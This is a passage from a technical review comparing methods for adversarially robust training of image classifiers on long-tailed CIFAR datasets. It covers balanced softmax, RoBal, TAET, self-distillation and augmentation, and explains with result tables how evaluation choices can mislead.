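| Class weights, with focal loss | 66.77% / 21.07% | 62.76% / 27.77% | 62.78% / 27.94% |

Balanced softmax raised clean accuracy by 9.0 points when used in the training loss and by 1.8 points when used in the attack. A better attack may still be possible, because using balanced softmax in the attack pushes images harder towards the common classes.

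The margin subtracts a constant from the true class's logit, which multiplies the whole gradient by a positive number without changing its direction. Signed PGD therefore takes the same steps as it does with cross-entropy, yet the AutoAttack score in the margin row is 1.45 points higher. Chance or a testing error is enough to explain differences of that size in this table.

Robustness fell by 5.7 points in the last row, where only the attack changed. This is compatible with the argument that a class weight cancels in the PGD step, because the row combines the weights with focal loss, which Wu and colleagues apply to a separate yes-or-no loss for each class. The attack loss then has ten terms, and changing their relative sizes can change the direction of the attack. The higher clean accuracy and lower robustness suggest that the model trained against a weaker attack.

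### What RoBal adds to balanced softmax

RoBal changes the last layer of the network as well as the loss. To offset the shorter weight vectors of rare classes, its cosine classifier ignores all lengths and uses only the angle $\theta_i$ between the features and each class's weight vector:

$$z_i = s \cos\theta_i, \qquad s = 10$$

The training loss then combines balanced softmax with a margin. Balanced softmax requires the truck logit to lead the airplane logit by 3.9 points on truck images, but it lets the airplane logit trail by the same amount on airplane images, so the common classes may end up poorly separated. RoBal's margin lowers the true class's logit during training by an amount that grows with class size, which reduces the 3.9-point allowance by 1.2 points at the usual setting. The fourth component is the penalty term from TRADES.

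Yue and colleagues added these components one at a time to plain adversarial training of a ResNet-18:

| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 54.91% | 28.05% | 26.75% |
| with balanced softmax | 70.21% | 31.91% | 29.48% |
| and cosine classifier | 71.99% | 34.73% | 28.43% |
| and TRADES penalty | 69.31% | 34.87% | 28.64% |
| and class-aware margin (full RoBal) | 70.34% | 35.93% | 29.54% |

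Balanced softmax accounts for 2.73 of the 2.79 points that RoBal gains under AutoAttack. The other three components add four points under PGD and almost nothing under AutoAttack. The last two rows use a stronger setting of balanced softmax (1.5 instead of 1), so the differences between rows do not perfectly isolate the effect of each component.

Even balanced softmax may do little more than shift the boundaries between classes. Wu and colleagues took a model from plain adversarial training and, at test time, subtracted the logarithm of each class's size from that class's logit. This gave 74.25% clean accuracy and 30.45% under AutoAttack, within a quarter of a percentage point of the results from training with balanced softmax. The correction needs no retraining and no change to the attack, so any method that modifies plain adversarial training should have to beat it.

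### Evening out the losses of the classes

Class size is an imperfect guide to which classes need help, since cats are both common and weak. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *TAET*, use the average loss $L_c$ of each class instead. Their method spends the first 40 of 100 epochs on ordinary cross-entropy, then trains on adversarial examples with

$$0.1 \left[ \frac{1}{C}\sum_c L_c + \frac{1}{C}\sum_c (L_c - \bar{L})^2 + \sum_c \left( \frac{L_c}{\sum_j L_j} \right)^2 \right]$$

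where $\bar{L}$ is the mean of the class losses. The first term counts every class equally, and the other two penalise differences between classes.

Those penalties can reward the model for getting worse. If two classes have losses of 1 and 3, the terms in the bracket are 2, 1 and 0.625, which add up to 3.625. If the easier class's loss then rises to 3, the terms become 3, 0 and 0.5, and the total falls to 3.5.

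In the TAET paper's tests at an imbalance ratio of 10, TAET reached 30.57% under AutoAttack and balanced softmax reached 25.26%. Starting with cross-entropy added 1.04 points of robustness and 7.19 points of clean accuracy. When Zhao and colleagues reran both methods, TAET was 3.4 to 6.2 points more robust than balanced softmax on CIFAR-10-LT's tail classes, depending on the network, but 0.4 to 1.7 points less robust on CIFAR-100-LT's. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10-LT was lower on all three networks, by up to 4.6 points.

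### More varied images

Data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images before the attack perturbs them, gets more use out of the few images in rare classes. Yue and colleagues combined balanced softmax with RandAugment, which picks from fourteen operations such as rotating an image or changing its brightness. On ResNet-18, clean accuracy rose from 68.89% to 70.86% and AutoAttack accuracy from 31.78% to 34.24%. On WideResNet-34-10, AutoAugment, a similar scheme, raised AutoAttack accuracy from 32.80% to 37.15%. Training took less than 1% longer.

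Using a variety of operations seems to matter more than using any particular one. Only one of the fourteen operations, changing the contrast, improved robustness by itself, and three clearly reduced it. But AutoAttack accuracy was higher when Yue and colleagues included those three (34.24%) than when they left them out (32.12%).

Generated images helped even more. The same group trained a diffusion model, a type of image generator, on CIFAR-10-LT and produced 100,000 images of each class. With these as 70% of the training data, a ResNet-18 reached 72.61% clean accuracy and 39.48% under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack figure is 7.7 points above balanced softmax alone, a larger gain than balanced softmax had made over plain training. The generated set is both large and balanced, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of size from that of balance. It also leaves open how much the truck class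 gained, since the generator had only 100 real truck images to learn from.

### Learning from a balanced teacher

Resampling the existing images is another way to balance the data. Cho, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, use it to train a second model, the teacher. At an imbalance ratio of 50, they give the teacher 2,500 images per class, which means discarding half the airplanes and repeating each truck 25 times. After 30 epochs of adversarial training, the teacher guides the main model, which still trains on the full long-tailed set:

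$$\ell_{\mathrm{BS}}\big(f(x+\delta), y\big) + \alpha\, \ell_{\mathrm{KD}}\big(f(x+\delta), f_B(x)\big)$$

The first term is balanced softmax. The second term pulls the main model's prediction for the perturbed image towards the teacher's prediction for the clean one. The attack is ordinary PGD.

At the best checkpoint of a ResNet-18, re-weighting adversarial example generation raised AutoAttack accuracy from 32.27% for balanced softmax to 34.32%, and clean accuracy from 68.43% to 70.81%. PGD accuracy on the tail classes rose far more, from 22.0% to 36.9%. These runs used only random crops and flips, so the gain doesn't come from stronger augmentation.

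The theory behind the method supports balancing in general more than it supports using a teacher. Cho and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier on two Gaussian classes, adversarial training leaves the rare class less robust than ordinary training does. With two features, class means at ±1, a perturbation budget of 0.5 and an imbalance ratio of 5, their formulas give a robust error for the rare class of 67% after adversarial training and 45% after ordinary training. The whole difference comes from the boundary's offset, so the argument has the same limit as RobustLT's two-class model once balanced softmax is in use. They also observed the effect on the tail of CIFAR-10-LT, but with an attack of only 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget.

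### Adding loss terms to RobustLT

Zhao and colleagues' confusion-geometry method combines an attack-side change with several loss-side ones. It perturbs the images with RobustLT's class-wise budgets, then minimises

$$\ell_{\mathrm{BS}}\big(f(x), y\big) + w_y \beta_y\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x) \,\|\, p(x+\delta)\big) + \lambda\, w_y \sum_{j \ne y} G_{yj} \big[ m - z_y + z_j \big]_+$$

The loss in the first term is computed on the clean image. The last term uses the logits of the perturbed image and penalises the model when the true class's logit does not exceed a competing class's logit by at least $m$. Every ten epochs, the algorithm attacks part of the training set and raises $w_y$ and $\beta_y$ for classes with low robust accuracy.

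Each class $y$ keeps only the three competitors $j$ with the largest weights $G_{yj}$. The weight is the product of how often the model misclassifies class $y$ as class $j$ under attack, the square root of $j$'s size relative to the largest class, and the inverse distance between the two classes' average features. If the model misclassifies trucks as airplanes and as ships equally often and the distances are equal, the airplane pair gets 5.7 times the weight of the ship pair.

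Zhao and colleagues ablate the loss terms using TRADES as the base method on a ResNet. Combining this ablation with their separate results for TRADES and RobustLT gives a rough breakdown of the gain. The tail is the eight rarest classes, and the attack is 20-step PGD.

| Version | Clean, tail | Robust, all classes | Robust, tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 43.91% | 30.13% | 16.66% |
| with RobustLT's budgets | 44.01% | 31.38% | 18.57% |
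| and balanced softmax | 58.79% | 32.96% | 22.31% |
| and class weights and margins | 62.39% | 34.92% | 27.06% |

Changing the attack budgets accounts for 1.9 of the 10.4 points gained in tail robustness and almost none of the gain in clean accuracy. The share is uncertain, because the same change added 5.3 points on another network, PreActResNet. The ablation also doesn't test the full method without the changed budgets, which would show whether they still matter once the loss has changed.

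Removing the margins lowered tail robustness by 2.5 points but raised overall robustness by half a point. Removing either $w_y$ or $\beta_y$ lowered tail robustness by about two points. The similarity is unsurprising because the two factors multiply each other in the second term and both depend on the same robust accuracy. The algorithm measures that accuracy on training images. A model that has memorised its 100 truck images may look robust on them, and the class would then get too little extra weight.

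### The methods in one set of runs

Zhao and colleagues tested most of these methods with the same network and attack. The table gives their results for a ResNet on CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance ratio of 50. The attack is again 20-step PGD, and the tail is again the eight rarest classes. They mention no extra augmentation for any row.

| Method | What it changes | Clean, all | Clean, tail | Robust, all | Robust, tail |
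|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | nothing | 56.33% | 46.27% | 26.28% | 13.19% |
| RobustLT on plain training | attack | 56.71% | 46.81% | 30.88% | 18.60% |
| DAFA on plain training | attack and loss | 64.14% | 56.91% | 30.51% | 21.26% |
| REAT | attack and loss | 69.59% | 63.79% | 31.41% | 21.91% |
| Balanced softmax | loss | 70.04% | 64.35% | 31.98% | 22.75% |
| TAET | loss | 65.45% | 59.80% | 33.32% | 26.12% |
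| RoBal | loss and last layer | 72.43% | 68.14% | 33.47% | 26.71% |
| Confusion-geometry on plain training | attack and loss | 71.80% | 68.15% | 35.31% | 27.93% |

RobustLT, the only method here that changes just the attack, gains 5.4 points of tail robustness over plain training. Balanced softmax gains 9.6 points. It also raises clean accuracy on the tail by 18 points, compared with half a point for RobustLT.

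RoBal comes within 1.2 points of the confusion-geometry method on tail robustness and matches it on clean accuracy, but its PGD scores need careful interpretation. Under AutoAttack on WRN-28-10, Zhao and colleagues report tail accuracies of 25.09% for their method, 24.53% for RoBal and 22.59% for balanced softmax. RoBal therefore beats balanced softmax by 1.94 points, an advantage that Yue and colleagues did not find. This disagreement is unresolved because neither group reports error bars for RoBal, and Zhao and colleagues' AutoAttack figures do not fit well with their PGD figures.

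### How the scores can mislead

A defense can look stronger than it is. For example, RoBal's accuracy under PGD fell by almost five points when Li and colleagues multiplied the logits by 10 in the attack. Yue and colleagues attribute such effects to the cosine classifier, whose normalisation shrinks the gradients.

Logits that are too close together are a more likely cause than small gradients, which should not matter much by themselves because PGD keeps only their signs. Suppose the nearest wrong class has a cosine of 0.4 and the eight others have 0.2. With $s = 10$, their logits are 4 and 2, and the eight distant classes together have slightly more weight in the gradient than the nearest one. Multiplying the logits by 10 removes almost all of the distant classes' weight.

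The attack used for evaluation can reverse the ranking of two methods. In Yue and colleagues' main results on ResNet-18, RoBal leads balanced softmax by 0.7 points under PGD but trails it by 2.2 under AutoAttack. The discrepancy is larger for the instance-reweighted method GAIRAT, where adding augmentation on WideResNet-34-10 raised PGD accuracy by 7.6 points but AutoAttack accuracy by only 0.15.

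The choice of checkpoint matters as much. Cho and colleagues claim a gain of 20.3 points in tail robustness on CIFAR-10-LT in their abstract. That is their lead over RoBal at the last checkpoint (36.2% against 15.9%), and it shrinks to 3.8 points at the best checkpoints. Their lead over balanced softmax under AutoAttack likewise shrinks from 6.3 points to 2.1. Scores at the best checkpoint are inflated for every method because it was chosen on the test images, but scores at the last checkpoint understate how well methods that overfit would do if training stopped earlier.

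Wang and colleagues tested every method at the last epoch, so some of TAET's lead over balanced softmax may come from less overfitting. Their test set also seems to be long-tailed. The truck scores are all whole percentages and the ship scores fit a class of 129 images, which suggests that the set has only about 100 truck images. Wang and colleagues average over classes, so the imbalance doesn't bias their overall scores, but it makes the tail scores noisy. TAET's 27% on trucks under PGD has a standard error of more than four points.

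Training details can matter more than the method. Yue and colleagues found that RoBal's released code cut the learning rate tenfold in every epoch after the 60th, although the RoBal paper describes only two cuts. Training practically stopped then, before the model could overfit. With the paper's schedule, robustness kept falling after the first cut. Changing only the batch size, from 64 to 512 images, lowered the AutoAttack accuracy of balanced softmax from 32.67% to 28.15%.

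### Do the gains add up?

The gains from changing the loss and the data mostly add up. Yue and colleagues trained models with balanced softmax, with augmentation, with both and with neither. The table shows the gains over plain adversarial training under AutoAttack, in percentage points.

| Dataset and network | Augmentation | Balanced softmax | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT, ResNet-18 | +0.1 | +6.0 | +8.5 |
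| CIFAR-10-LT, WideResNet-34-10 | +4.6 | +5.7 | +10.1 |
| CIFAR-100-LT, ResNet-18 | +3.6 | +2.4 | +5.3 |
| CIFAR-100-LT, WideResNet-34-10 | +3.8 | +2.4 | +5.8 |

In three of the four settings, the joint gain is slightly below the sum of the separate gains. On CIFAR-10-LT with ResNet-18, augmentation barely improves plain training and lowers its clean accuracy by five points, but it helps when combined with balanced softmax. On CIFAR-100-LT, which is less imbalanced (a ratio of 10) but has few images per class, augmentation improves robustness more than changing the loss does.

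Changing the attack improves this combination less reliably. RobustLT improved it considerably on WRN-28-10 but only slightly on the two ResNets. REAT with augmentation scored 0.4 to 2.4 points lower than balanced softmax with augmentation in all four of Yue and colleagues' settings.

Changing the attack might help even less once generated images are added. If those images made up 70% of the training data and were split equally among the classes, airplanes would outnumber trucks by about 2.5 to 1 instead of 50 to 1. RobustLT's formula would still give the two classes different budgets, because the budgets depend only weakly on the imbalance ratio. Its settings would therefore need retuning before a test could show whether uneven budgets still help.
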